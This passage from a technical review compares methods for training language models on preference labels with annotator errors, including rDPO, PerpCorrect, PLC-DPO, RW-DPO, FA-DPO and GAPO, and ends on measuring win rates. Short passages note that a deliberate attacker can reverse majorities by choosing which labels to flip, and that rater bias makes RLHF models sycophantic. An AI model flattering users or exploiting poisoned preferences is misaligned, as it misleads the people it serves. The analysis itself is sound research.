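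At ε = 0.4 and a margin of 2, the two terms in the denominator are 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53 and 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.05, so the label is correct with probability 0.92. At a margin of −2, the terms are 0.07 and 0.35, so the probability is 0.17.

Expectation–maximisation (EM) turns this rule into a training method. It starts with a model and a guess at ε, and computes $c$ for every pair. It then trains the model on the mixed loss $c\,\ell(g) + (1-c)\,\ell(-g)$, sets ε to the average of $1-c$, and repeats. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use EM to reweight pairs this way in *RE-PO*, a method they earlier called RPO, and apply it to DPO, IPO and two other preference losses. They prove that it recovers the annotators' true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated and every update uses the whole dataset.

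Under the mixed loss, a pair's gradient weight is $c - \sigma(g)$. At ε = 0.4, this is 0.04 at a margin of 2 and 0.05 at a margin of −2, compared with 0.12 and 0.88 under DPO. The label at a margin of −2 is probably wrong, but the loss still pushes the model slightly towards it. If ε is known and $c$ is recomputed at every step, the gradient is identical to that of the forward correction, so what EM adds is the estimate of ε.

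Good calibration is hard to get from contaminated data. At the start of training every margin is 0, so with ε = 0.4, $c$ is 0.6 for every pair. A model that fits the diluted preferences has margins between −0.41 and 0.41, so $c$ ranges only from 0.50 to 0.69. If the model memorises the training pairs instead, even the flipped ones have positive margins and look correct.

### How a wrong model confirms its own errors

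Bayes' rule uses the model's margins as they are, even when they are wrong. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.4, A then wins 58 per cent of the labels. If the model favours B by a margin of 2, the rule gives each label for A a 0.17 chance of being correct and each label for B a 0.92 chance.

If ε stays fixed at 0.4, refitting the model to the mixed labels raises its probability for A from 0.12 to 0.13. The probability moves in the right direction, but very slowly.

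If the method also re-estimates ε from these labels, the estimate rises to 52 per cent after one round and settles at about 61 per cent, while the probability for A stays near 0.13. We can't rule this answer out from the labels alone. In a large dataset with one shared flip rate, other pairs would keep the estimate closer to the true rate. The risk is greater when a method estimates a separate rate for each annotator, because an annotator who is right where the model is wrong will look unreliable. The proof in *RE-PO* avoids this problem by assuming perfect calibration.

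Reversing every label with $c$ below one half is worse still. All the labels for A become labels for B, so no label contradicts the model's error, and training pushes the margin further in the wrong direction. Once the model favours B by a margin of 4, the probability it gives to an original label for A has fallen from 0.17 to 0.03.

### Starting from trusted pairs

Trusted labels can break this circle. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, start from about 50 pairs known to be correct. Their method, PerpCorrect, trains a separate copy of the language model on these pairs with DPO and uses the copy to inspect the noisy data. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token. For each pair, PerpCorrect computes

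$$\text{PPLDiff} = \log \text{PPL}(y_w) - \log \text{PPL}(y_l)$$

A high value means the copy assigns a lower probability to the response labelled preferred than to the rejected one, which suggests that the labels were flipped. Unlike DPO's margin, PPLDiff averages over tokens and doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probabilities.

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of PPLDiff, so the values should form two overlapping bell curves, with correct labels centred at some value $-m$ and flipped ones at $+m$. PerpCorrect fits both curves with the same standard deviation $s$, and their relative sizes give an estimate of ε. It then assumes that the pairs with the lowest values are correct, reverses those with the highest values, and trains the copy on both groups along with the trusted pairs. Each round uses a larger share of the data, and the curves move apart as the copy improves. Finally,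 PerpCorrect reverses every label above the point where the curves cross:

$$x^* = \frac{s^2}{2m}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

A label at this point is as likely to be flipped as correct, so this is Bayes' rule with a cut-off of one half. (The paper sometimes places the flips below the threshold, which contradicts its definition of PPLDiff.)

The overlap between the curves predicts how many errors will remain. If their centres are two standard deviations apart and ε = 0.4, the rule reverses 79 per cent of the flipped labels and 11 per cent of the correct ones, leaving 15 per cent of all labels wrong. PerpCorrect keeps the repaired dataset from the round with the smallest overlap. The predicted error rate is only as reliable as the assumed shapes of the two curves.

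The results depend heavily on the number of trusted pairs. On Golden HH with 40 per cent flips, Kong and colleagues report a final accuracy for Llama-2-7B of 81 per cent with 10 trusted pairs, 94 per cent with 30 and 95 per cent with 50. A few dozen pairs may be enough for the copy to learn GPT-4's style, which reveals many of the flips in that dataset. PerpCorrect also beat DPO on the harder OpenAssistant data, but its accuracy there was only 68 per cent. The copy is as large as the final model, and the method has to retrain it and rescan the data several times.

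Meta-reweighting instead uses trusted pairs to learn how much weight each noisy pair should have. Its inner level trains the language model on the weighted noisy pairs, and its outer level adjusts the weighting rule so that the trained model does better on the trusted pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* proves that, under ideal conditions, training with the best weights leads to the same optimum as training on clean labels.

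In that paper's method, a small network sets each pair's weight from the sum and the difference of the two responses' implicit rewards (β times their log-probability ratios to the reference model). The language model trains with these weights, and the outer level then computes how adjusting the weighting network would have changed the result. This requires derivatives through the training itself, which the paper approximates by perturbing the LoRA parameters slightly in opposite directions and comparing the results.

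The paper then describes a version of the method that uses no trusted pairs. This version translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the model's preference between the two responses stays the same. But a model that wrongly favours long answers will usually favour them for both versions of the prompt, so this test can't detect the error. The proof no longer applies, because it assumes clean labels at the outer level.

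### Telling flips from ties

PLC-DPO uses no trusted pairs, but it allows for a third possibility, that a pair has no clear winner. In each training step, it subtracts a running average from the pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get a standardised margin $z$. It then computes three scores:

$$s_{\text{clean}} = \log\pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{flip}} = \log\pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = \log\pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

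The π terms are fixed starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the scores change with $z$. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that add up to 1. These weights multiply the ordinary loss $\ell(g)$, the reversed loss $\ell(-g)$, and a tie loss that is smallest when the margin is 0. PLC-DPO blends the result with ordinary DPO and corrects more strongly when one of the three weights dominates. The first 7 per cent of training uses DPO alone.

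Subtracting the average can make a label look wrong even when the model agrees with it. If the average margin is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 2 has $z = -1$. With equal starting weights and the default settings, 91 per cent of that pair's weight goes to the flip state. In an experiment with only 5 per cent added flips, *PLC-DPO* reports that the flip state had the largest weight for 26 per cent of pairs. Errors already in the data may account for some of these, since a separate reward model disagreed with 23 per cent of the original labels.

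The method has trouble telling ties from flips. The paper tested a trained model on data in which about 30 per cent of the pairs were exact ties. These pairs had a higher average tie weight than the others (0.094 compared with 0.084), but the difference in average flip weight was larger (0.194 compared with 0.127).

The researchers also tested for self-confirmation. Extending the initial DPO phase from 7 to 30 per cent of training barely changed how well the flip weights separated flipped pairs from the rest. Removing both the initial phase and the confidence check lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0 to 48.9 per cent, so acting on early margins does harm. However, random flips are a weak test because self-confirmation is most dangerous when the model makes a systematic error. When the added flips were on difficult pairs, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unmodified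 one only 29 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from a final 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the method corrected flipped and clean pairs equally strongly. Detection was better in the *PLC-DPO* paper, possibly because its weights were accumulated throughout training. PLC-DPO still matched the win rate of RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, so its gains may have little to do with finding flipped pairs.

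### Leaving most labels alone

RW-DPO trusts a label completely unless the model clearly contradicts it. Each pair has a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the observed label has probability

$$w\,\sigma(g) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-g)$$

This is the forward correction with a separate flip rate, $1-w$, for each pair. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 ignores the pair, and 0 reverses its label. If the weights were unconstrained, the method could treat every label that conflicts with the model's ranking as wrong, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering $w$. The penalty levels off at very low weights, so it stays finite even when a label is fully reversed.

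One cycle starts from a short DPO fit. RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread, without subtracting the average, to get $z$. Pairs with $z \ge -c$ keep a weight of 1, where $c$ is now a cut-off chosen by the user. For the other pairs, it sets

$$w = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\varpi\,(1+t)}{2t\,(1+\varpi)}\right\}, \qquad t = \tanh\frac{|z|}{2}$$

The slope of the penalty, $\varpi$, starts at $e^c - 1$ and falls as $w$ falls. The model then trains on the reweighted pairs, and the cycle repeats. In the language-model experiments $c$ was 0.85, so a pair at $z = -2$ has a first weight of 0.66 and a final weight of 0.64. No weight can fall below 0.54 at these settings, so RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspect labels in these experiments but never reversed them.

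Luo and colleagues first tested detection in simulations with 5 or 10 per cent of labels flipped, all on clear preferences. RW-DPO flagged 95 per cent of the flips (its recall), and 91 per cent of its flags were correct (its precision). PLC-DPO had a recall of 99 per cent but a precision of only 35 per cent. Trimming, a much simpler method that drops the pairs that fit worst, had a recall of 94 per cent and a precision of 95 per cent. The reliability weights were therefore no better than trimming at finding flips in these simulations.

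### What a single label can reveal

Even someone who knew everyone's true preferences could not find every flip. Let $d$ be the true margin, the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct beforehand, any method that sees only that label makes a mistake with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

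This is 1 per cent for a preference of 99 to 1, 10 per cent for 90 to 10, and 40 per cent for 60 to 40.

With $n$ pairs of equal margin $|d|$, the expected number of mistakes is roughly $n e^{-|d|}$, which falls below one only when $|d|$ exceeds $\log n$. The theorem shows that the best possible test recovers every flip, with probability approaching 1, if every true margin is at least slightly larger than $\log n$. If a fixed share of the pairs has margins below some constant, the probability of recovering every flip approaches zero for any method. For 20,000 pairs, $\log n$ is 9.9, which corresponds to preference odds of about 20,000 to 1. Real preference data contain many near ties, so no method can recover every flip from one label per pair.

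A flipped label on a near tie looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, if the true preference is closer than 60 to 40, the best guess is that the label is correct, whichever response it favours. Since these flips do little harm, a method that finds only flips where the preference is clear could still help.

Luo and colleagues also prove that RW-DPO can find nearly all of the detectable flips when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong. The proof assumes a linear model, preferences that become clearer as the dataset grows, and a first DPO fit that points in nearly the right direction. In one of their examples, RW-DPO starts from a wrong fit and stays close to it. The proof does not cover the settings in their language-model experiments.

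### Drop, weaken or reverse?

If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, dropping a flipped pair raises the total by 1 and dropping a correct pair lowers it by 1. Reversing the label instead doubles both changes. Reversing a group of flagged labels therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of those labels are wrong. Dropping the flagged pairs lowers the flip rate if they contain a larger share of flips than the data as a whole.

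On a real language model, precision was far lower than in the simulations. Luo and colleagues found that, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RW-DPO flagged about 30 per cent of the flipped labels at every flip rate tested, but also 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. The table shows how many clean pairs 100 noisy pairs would be worth under each response to a flag, calculated from these rates and the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The last column gives the weight for flagged pairs that maximises this number when all other pairs have a weight of 1. The row for 40 per cent is an extrapolation that uses the detection rates measured at 30 per cent.

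| Flip rate | Precision of flags | Worth if left alone | Worth if dropped | Worth if reversed | Best weight for flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 64 | 62 | 45 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 36 | 38 | 29 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 50% | 16 | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| 40% (extrapolated) | 60% | 4 | 7 | 8 | −0.7 |

At low flip rates, most flagged labels are correct, so it is best to reduce their weight only slightly. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, flagged labels are about as likely to be wrong as right, so it is best to drop them. Reversing them is worthwhile only under heavy contamination, where it would double the value of the data, though that value is very low to begin with.

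The table overstates how well reversal works because it treats the remaining errors as random. A method reverses a correct label when the label conflicts with the model's prediction, so every such error reinforces a mistake the model already makes. Dropping suspect pairs avoids this but loses difficult pairs that the model could have learned from. A label given less weight can still correct the model if many other labels are consistent with it.

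One experiment favours reversal. On UltraFeedback without added flips, *PLC-DPO* reports an average win rate against DPO of 59.0 per cent for the full method, 51.6 per cent without the reversed loss, and 53.4 per cent for a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because there is no record of which labels were wrong, the results can't show that the reversed loss worked by repairing labels.

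A stricter rule would make reversal safer. In simulations, Luo and colleagues set RW-DPO to reverse only the labels that the model contradicted most strongly, and at least 98 per cent of its reversals were correct. It found 85 per cent of the flipped labels when all of them were on very clear preferences (true margins of at least 4.5), but only 27 per cent when margins could be as low as 1.5.

### Relabelling and second annotations

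The simple alternative is to have people label the pairs again. A single label can't show how reliable it is, and Luo and colleagues note that estimating reliabilities strictly between 0 and 1 requires repeat annotations or further assumptions. Repeat annotations also show directly where annotators disagree. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with several annotators per pair, the annotators were unanimous on only 42 per cent of pairs.

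For training, a second ordinary label on a pair is no more useful than a label on a new pair. Suppose each pair has an agreed better response, and two annotators each make independent errors 40 per cent of the time. They will disagree on 48 per cent of pairs. Discarding those pairs lowers the flip rate to 31 per cent but removes almost half the data. By the measure in the table, 200 labels used this way are equivalent to about 7.7 clean pairs, compared with 8 if each label goes to a different pair.

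Second labels are more useful for measuring the flip rate, ε. If errors are independent, two annotators disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so the disagreement rate gives an estimate of ε. However, when ε is near 50 per cent, the disagreement rate hardly changes with it. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, 1,000 pairs labelled twice give an estimate with a standard error of about four percentage points. This method also counts any difference in taste as error. An expert who made no mistakes could match that precision by checking about 150 randomly chosen pairs.

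Expert labels may also be the better purchase for training. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, reliable labels would be better value than ordinary ones if they cost less than 25 times as much. This comparison does not account for the smaller set covering fewer prompts.

Detection methods can help decide which pairs to check. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues with 30 per cent flips, RW-DPO flagged 18 per cent of the 19,852 pairs, or about 3,600. If experts correctly relabelled all the flagged pairs, the flip rate would fall from 30 to 21 per cent, whereas checking the same number of random pairs would lower it only to 25 per cent. Estimating the flip rate requires a separate random sample, because flagged pairs contain more errors than average and would make the estimate too high.

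## Do the methods still work when label errors are not random?

Most of the methods so far assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong, but in practice that chance depends on the pair. A tired annotator might pick the longer of two answers without reading either closely, and would then be wrong mainly when the shorter one is better. Errors like this can do much more damage than random flips at the same rate, because the wrong labels all favour the same kind of answer.

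### How one-sided errors teach a preference for length

Suppose everyone agrees which response in each pair is better, and the shorter one is better in half of the pairs. Annotators make no mistakes when the longer response is better, but reverse 80 per cent of the labels when the shorter one is, so the overall flip rate is 40 per cent. If flips were random at that rate, 60 per cent of the labels would still favour the better response, and a model with enough data would rank every pair correctly. With the one-sided errors, the labels favour the longer response every time it is better and 80 per cent of the time it is worse. A model with unlimited data would then learn to prefer the longer response every time, which is wrong for half of the pairs.

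rDPO makes this worse. With ε = 0.4, it converts the longer response's 80 per cent share into (0.8 − 0.4)/0.2 = 2, so training pushes the model towards longer answers without limit. Any correction based on a single average rate below one half has the same problem. It can move the estimated preference closer to 50 per cent or further away, but never to the other side. Losses that discount disagreement don't help either, because once the model prefers long answers, they discount the correct labels for short ones.

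A lower error rate can also reverse preferences. If annotators flip 40 per cent of the choices in favour of the shorter response and none of the others, the shorter response gets most of the labels only when more than 83 per cent of people prefer it. The overall flip rate would be 20 per cent if people preferred shorter and longer responses equally often.

### When can the true preference be recovered?

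Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer the shorter response in a pair. Let $a$ be the chance that a label for the shorter response gets flipped, and $b$ the chance for the longer one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the share of labels that the shorter response wins, which can be solved for $p$:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - b}{1-a-b}$$

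In the length example, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0. When the shorter response is better, it wins 20 per cent of the labels, and the formula correctly gives 0.2/0.2 = 1. Someone who knew both rates could therefore recover every preference if $a + b$ is below 1.

Without the error rates, the labels can't show whether annotators really prefer longer answers or chose them by mistake, because the one observed share depends on three unknowns. Annotators who made no mistakes and really did prefer longer answers would produce exactly the labels in the example.

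The ranking is still recoverable if $a = b$ for each pair and both are below one half, even if the rate is unknown and varies from pair to pair. Flips then move each share towards 50 per cent without crossing it. Menon and colleagues prove that any method that approaches the best possible classifier on such labels also approaches the best one for clean labels. Its excess error on clean labels can be up to $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$ times its excess error on the flipped labels, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate of any item. That factor is 10 if $\rho_{\max}$ is 45 per cent. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to treat each item separately. The strength of each preference remains unknown.

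Liang and colleagues argue that label-dependent errors are equivalent to random ones for preference pairs, because swapping the order of the responses also swaps the label. This is true of errors that depend on which response the annotator saw first, if the order was random. However, swapping the order doesn't change which response is longer, so the argument doesn't cover a bias towards length.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that when the two flip rates may differ and vary freely, the worst-case error of any classifier is at least proportional to the average flip rate, however much data it has. This holds even if the data include items whose correct label is certain, which would be enough to estimate a single flip rate. Ordinary training without correction already matches this limit up to a constant factor. Doing better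 requires clean labels or strong assumptions about the label errors.

Repeat labels can replace some of those assumptions. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) shows that estimating flip rates for individual items generally requires several noisy labels per item, and *InstanT* (2023) puts the number at three. In a group of similar pairs with three labels each, the shorter response can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes. The frequencies of these outcomes give three independent numbers, enough to solve for $p$, $a$ and $b$, whereas two labels give only two. This works only if the annotators' errors are independent given the correct answer. If the same misleading passage fools all three, their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

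This is consistent with the finding by Gao and colleagues that three types of noise did similar harm. In all three, the chance of an error depended at most on the size of the reward gap, not on length or any other particular feature of the responses. At noise rates below 50 per cent, the better response in every pair was therefore still more likely to be labelled as preferred. Training on this kind of noise can't give a model a consistent bias, so the experiment couldn't measure how much harm such a bias does.

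### FA-DPO

FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), the method introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. It models annotation in two stages. The annotator first chooses a response according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then something external, such as distraction or tampering, may reverse the label. The chance of reversal for pair $i$ is

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\omega \cdot h_i + \omega_0)$$

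where $h_i$ is a list of six features and training sets the weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$. The features are the average and the absolute difference, across the two responses, of their lengths, their log-probabilities and their implicit rewards. The loss is the forward correction, which builds the flips into the model's predicted label probabilities, with $\varepsilon_i$ in place of a single flip rate.

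A pair with a margin of −2 has a gradient weight of 0.43 if its estimated flip probability is 10 per cent, and 0.05 if that probability is 40 per cent. Above 50 per cent the weight is negative, so the model learns the opposite of the label. Training warms up with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the flip estimates and the language model.

The paper proves two results, each of which assumes what the other is meant to establish. If the flip probabilities are accurate, the corrected loss has the same minimiser as DPO on clean labels. If the language model already gives the true preference probabilities, the flip estimates converge quickly to the right values. Neither result shows that training will correct both the model and the flip estimates when both start out wrong.

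The choice of features matters more, because all six stay the same when the two responses are swapped. A pair's estimated flip probability therefore cannot depend on which response won. FA-DPO can learn that errors are common when the lengths differ greatly, but not that they occur only when the shorter response is better. In the length example, the warm-up would teach the model to prefer long answers. The remaining labels favouring short answers, which are all correct, would then look like the errors.

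The experiments used flips that FA-DPO can represent. The researchers created a random rule based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, adjusted it to cover a chosen fraction of the pairs, and reversed every label it covered. They then trained FA-DPO on these data with only the length features, so that its flip model would not match the rule exactly.

If ordinary DPO learned the labels reversed by such a rule as real preferences, it would also reverse its ranking on the fraction ε of test pairs that the rule covers. Its accuracy would change from $A$ with clean labels to $(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(1-A)$. The table compares this prediction with the measured accuracy of Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on clean test pairs.

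| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, predicted for DPO | DPO | FA-DPO | Golden HH, predicted for DPO | DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 68.2 | 73.1 | – | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| 10% | 64.6 | 61.8 | 67.2 | 89.1 | 93.5 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 60.9 | 58.6 | 69.8 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 57.3 | 55.4 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 99.0 |
| 40% | 53.6 | 51.9 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 58.6 | 98.8 |

DPO's accuracy was within five percentage points of the prediction throughout, which suggests that it learned the flipping rule almost as well as the preferences. On UltraFeedback, it lost 12.8 points when 30 per cent of labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues, using a model of similar size, found a loss of only 1.4 points when the same share of labels was flipped at random in a sample of UltraFeedback. rDPO did better than DPO at low flip rates, but at 40 per cent its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 47.7 per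 cent, worse than guessing.

FA-DPO lost very little accuracy, but the test suited it. When a fixed rule decides which labels are flipped, anyone who works out the rule can restore every label, whereas random flips destroy information that no flip model can recover. FA-DPO's near-perfect accuracy on Golden HH also suggests that length alone was enough to identify most of the flipped pairs.

FA-DPO improved written output less consistently. On UltraFeedback with 40 per cent flips, Pythia-1B's win rate against its own version before preference training was 69.8 per cent with FA-DPO and 64.4 per cent with DPO, a far smaller gap than in accuracy. DPO's win rate also rose from 56.4 to 64.7 per cent as flips increased from 20 to 30 per cent, so differences of several points may not mean much. The gaps were wider on larger models. With 40 per cent flips, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 68.5 per cent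 with FA-DPO and 56.1 per cent with DPO, and Mistral-7B's was 59.0 per cent with FA-DPO and 35.4 per cent with DPO.

The warm-up was important too, because the flip estimates are only useful if the language model starts out mostly right. On Golden HH with 20 per cent flips, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from about 98 per cent to between 77 and 85 per cent, depending on how often training switched between the two models.

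### GAPO and length-dependent flips

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, take a different approach with geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO), which doesn't model errors at all. GAPO checks how easily a small change to the model would undo what it has learned about each pair. Its margin $M_i$ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. For each batch, GAPO temporarily moves the parameters θ a short distance in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, giving $\tilde\theta$. It then measures how far each pair's margin falls:

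$$\Gamma_i = M_i(\theta) - M_i(\tilde\theta), \qquad \text{weight} = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma_i)$$

Here β and γ are constants. Pairs whose margins fall furthest get the least weight. For a small step, $\Gamma_i$ is large when a pair has a large gradient or pushes the model in the same direction as the rest of the batch. Giving these pairs less weight could weaken a bias that many wrong labels share, or equally a correct preference that many pairs share.

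When 20 per cent of the labels were flipped at random, the flipped pairs had an average weight 16.9 per cent lower than the others by the end of the first epoch. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30 per cent were flipped. GAPO therefore reduces the influence of wrong labels only moderately, and most of the pairs to which it gives the lowest weights are correct.

Cho and colleagues also tested label flips that depend on response length. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with labels flipped to favour shorter responses, the reverse of the bias in the earlier example. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

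| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, random flips | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

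Length-dependent flips harmed every method more than random flips did, at every flip rate. Once a fifth of the labels were flipped this way, Dr. DPO ranked the worse response higher more than half the time. One would expect this from a loss that gives less weight to labels that disagree with the model.

GAPO did best at moderate flip rates but only tied with DPO at 40 per cent. It was 3.5 points ahead with clean labels, so it lost more accuracy than DPO did. Cho and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the strongest method throughout. GAPO's 11.6-point lead over DPO at a flip rate of 10 per cent depends on an odd result for DPO, which scored lower there than at 20 or 30 per cent. The paper reports repeated training runs only for a comparison on clean labels, so chance could account for some of these differences.

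The experiment also can't show that GAPO's weighting is responsible for its lead. GAPO averages log-probabilities over tokens while DPO adds them up, and this difference alone could change how easily a model learns a length bias. SimPO, an existing method, uses the same average without GAPO's weighting, so it would have been a natural control, but the length-dependent test doesn't include it.

Even the random-flip results may not be a like-for-like comparison. GAPO's test follows the procedure in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Dr. DPO. That paper reports Dr. DPO's accuracy as 66.22 per cent with clean labels and 58.83 per cent with 40 per cent of labels flipped, and both figures match the table after rounding. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce both so closely, so Cho and colleagues may have copied them.

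### Deliberately chosen flips

Someone who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than random flips at the same rate, because they can reverse the majority on a particular choice by flipping just over half of its labels. If people agree on every choice and each choice has equally many labels, flipping 10 per cent of all labels can reverse the majority on almost 20 per cent of choices, whereas random flips at that rate would reverse none, given enough labels per choice. The worst-case bound from Im and Grigas likewise grows in proportion to the average flip rate. These limits are for simple classification, and a language model could do better or worse because it applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

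### What is known about real annotator errors

Real annotators' errors seem to be systematic. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from real rating data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. If the inconsistency had been random, much of it should have cancelled out in the averages. But removing annotators also changes whose values count, so some of the shift may reflect real disagreement.

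A shared preference for agreement would have the same effect as the bias towards length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour responses that affirm the user's stance, an ideal reward model trained on their choices does too. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels from the same raters wouldn't remove the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could also shift many raters' choices in the same direction.

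Robust methods are harder to test on real errors because nobody knows which labels are wrong. The usual approach is to train on a dataset as it is and see whether the robust method beats standard DPO. Wu and colleagues found that Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO on Anthropic-HH without added flips (66.2 against 63.6 per cent), and took this as a sign that the data already contained errors. But a robust method can also beat DPO on clean labels, for example because it takes larger training steps.

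FA-DPO's results on the original UltraFeedback labels are mixed. It ranked 73.1 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2 per cent for DPO, but its win rate was no higher (66.9 against 67.0 per cent). The test set excluded close calls but kept the dataset's own labels, which come from a language model. If that model favoured long answers in the training data, it probably did so in the test data too, and a method that learned the bias would score higher on ranking accuracy.

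## What does a win rate measure, and how uncertain is it?

FA-DPO ranked pairs better than DPO on the original UltraFeedback labels, but its win rate was no higher. This is possible because a model can rank existing responses well without writing good ones. A win rate measures the quality of the responses a model writes, but it also depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge.

### The choice of opponent

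Many papers use a fixed set of reference answers as the opponent. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, has 805 prompts with a reference answer to each, and a language model judges whether the tested model's answer is better. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses AlpacaEval 2.0 to evaluate models trained with DPO. A fixed opponent puts many models on one scale, but if it is very strong or very weak, nearly every model loses or wins on most prompts, so the models are hard to tell apart.

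Other papers compare the trained model with its starting model, as Gao and colleagues did. A win rate above 50 per cent then means that preference training helped. These win rates aren't comparable between papers, because a weak starting model is easier to beat.

In a head-to-head comparison, the judge chooses between the answers of two trained models. This is the most direct test of whether a new method beats DPO on the same labels. Separate win rates against a reference can't replace it. Suppose methods A and B both clearly beat the reference on 60 per cent of prompts and clearly lose on the rest, but A's answer is always slightly better than B's. Both have a 60 per cent win rate against the reference, but A wins every head-to-head comparison.

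Head-to-head results can also form a cycle. Suppose the judge ranks method A above B above C on a third of the prompts, B above C above A on another third, and C above A above B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the prompts. So a method that beats DPO can still lose to a method that DPO beats.

### Ties and the order of the answers

How ties are counted can change a win rate a great deal. Suppose a model wins on 170 of 500 prompts, loses on 130 and ties on 200. Counting each tie as half a win, as *PublicAgent* (2025) does, gives a win rate of 54 per cent. Leaving out the ties gives 57 per cent. Counting only outright wins gives 34 per cent, which looks like a defeat even though the model won more often than it lost.

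Some evaluations don't allow ties, so a judge that sees no difference in quality has to choose on some other basis, such as which answer came first.

Language-model judges often favour one position. For example, a judge might pick the first answer on 20 per cent of prompts whatever its quality, and judge the rest correctly. If two models are equally good and A's answer always comes first, A wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time. *PublicAgent* randomises the order, which removes A's advantage on average but makes each of those position-based verdicts random. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) recommends swapping the two responses. If the judge sees each pair in both orders and the evaluator averages the verdicts, the prompts decided by position become ties instead of random wins and losses. The win rate still moves towards 50 per cent, with a true 60 per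 cent appearing as 58, because the verdicts on those prompts don't depend on quality.

### Why the prompt is the unit of sampling

Judging 805 prompts in both orders produces 1,610 verdicts, but it doesn't double the sample. If the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, the second one adds no information. Treating all 1,610 as independent would wrongly reduce the standard error at a 50 per cent win rate from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2.

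Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. Let $x$ be the model's chance of winning on a particular prompt, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that comes from sampling a single answer to it. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the win rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\Big)$$

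Extra answers per prompt shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Extra prompts shrink both terms, so they have no such limit.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, lowering it raises the expected score from 67 to 75 per cent because the model answers differently. What a win rate measures therefore depends on the generation settings, so both methods should use the same ones.

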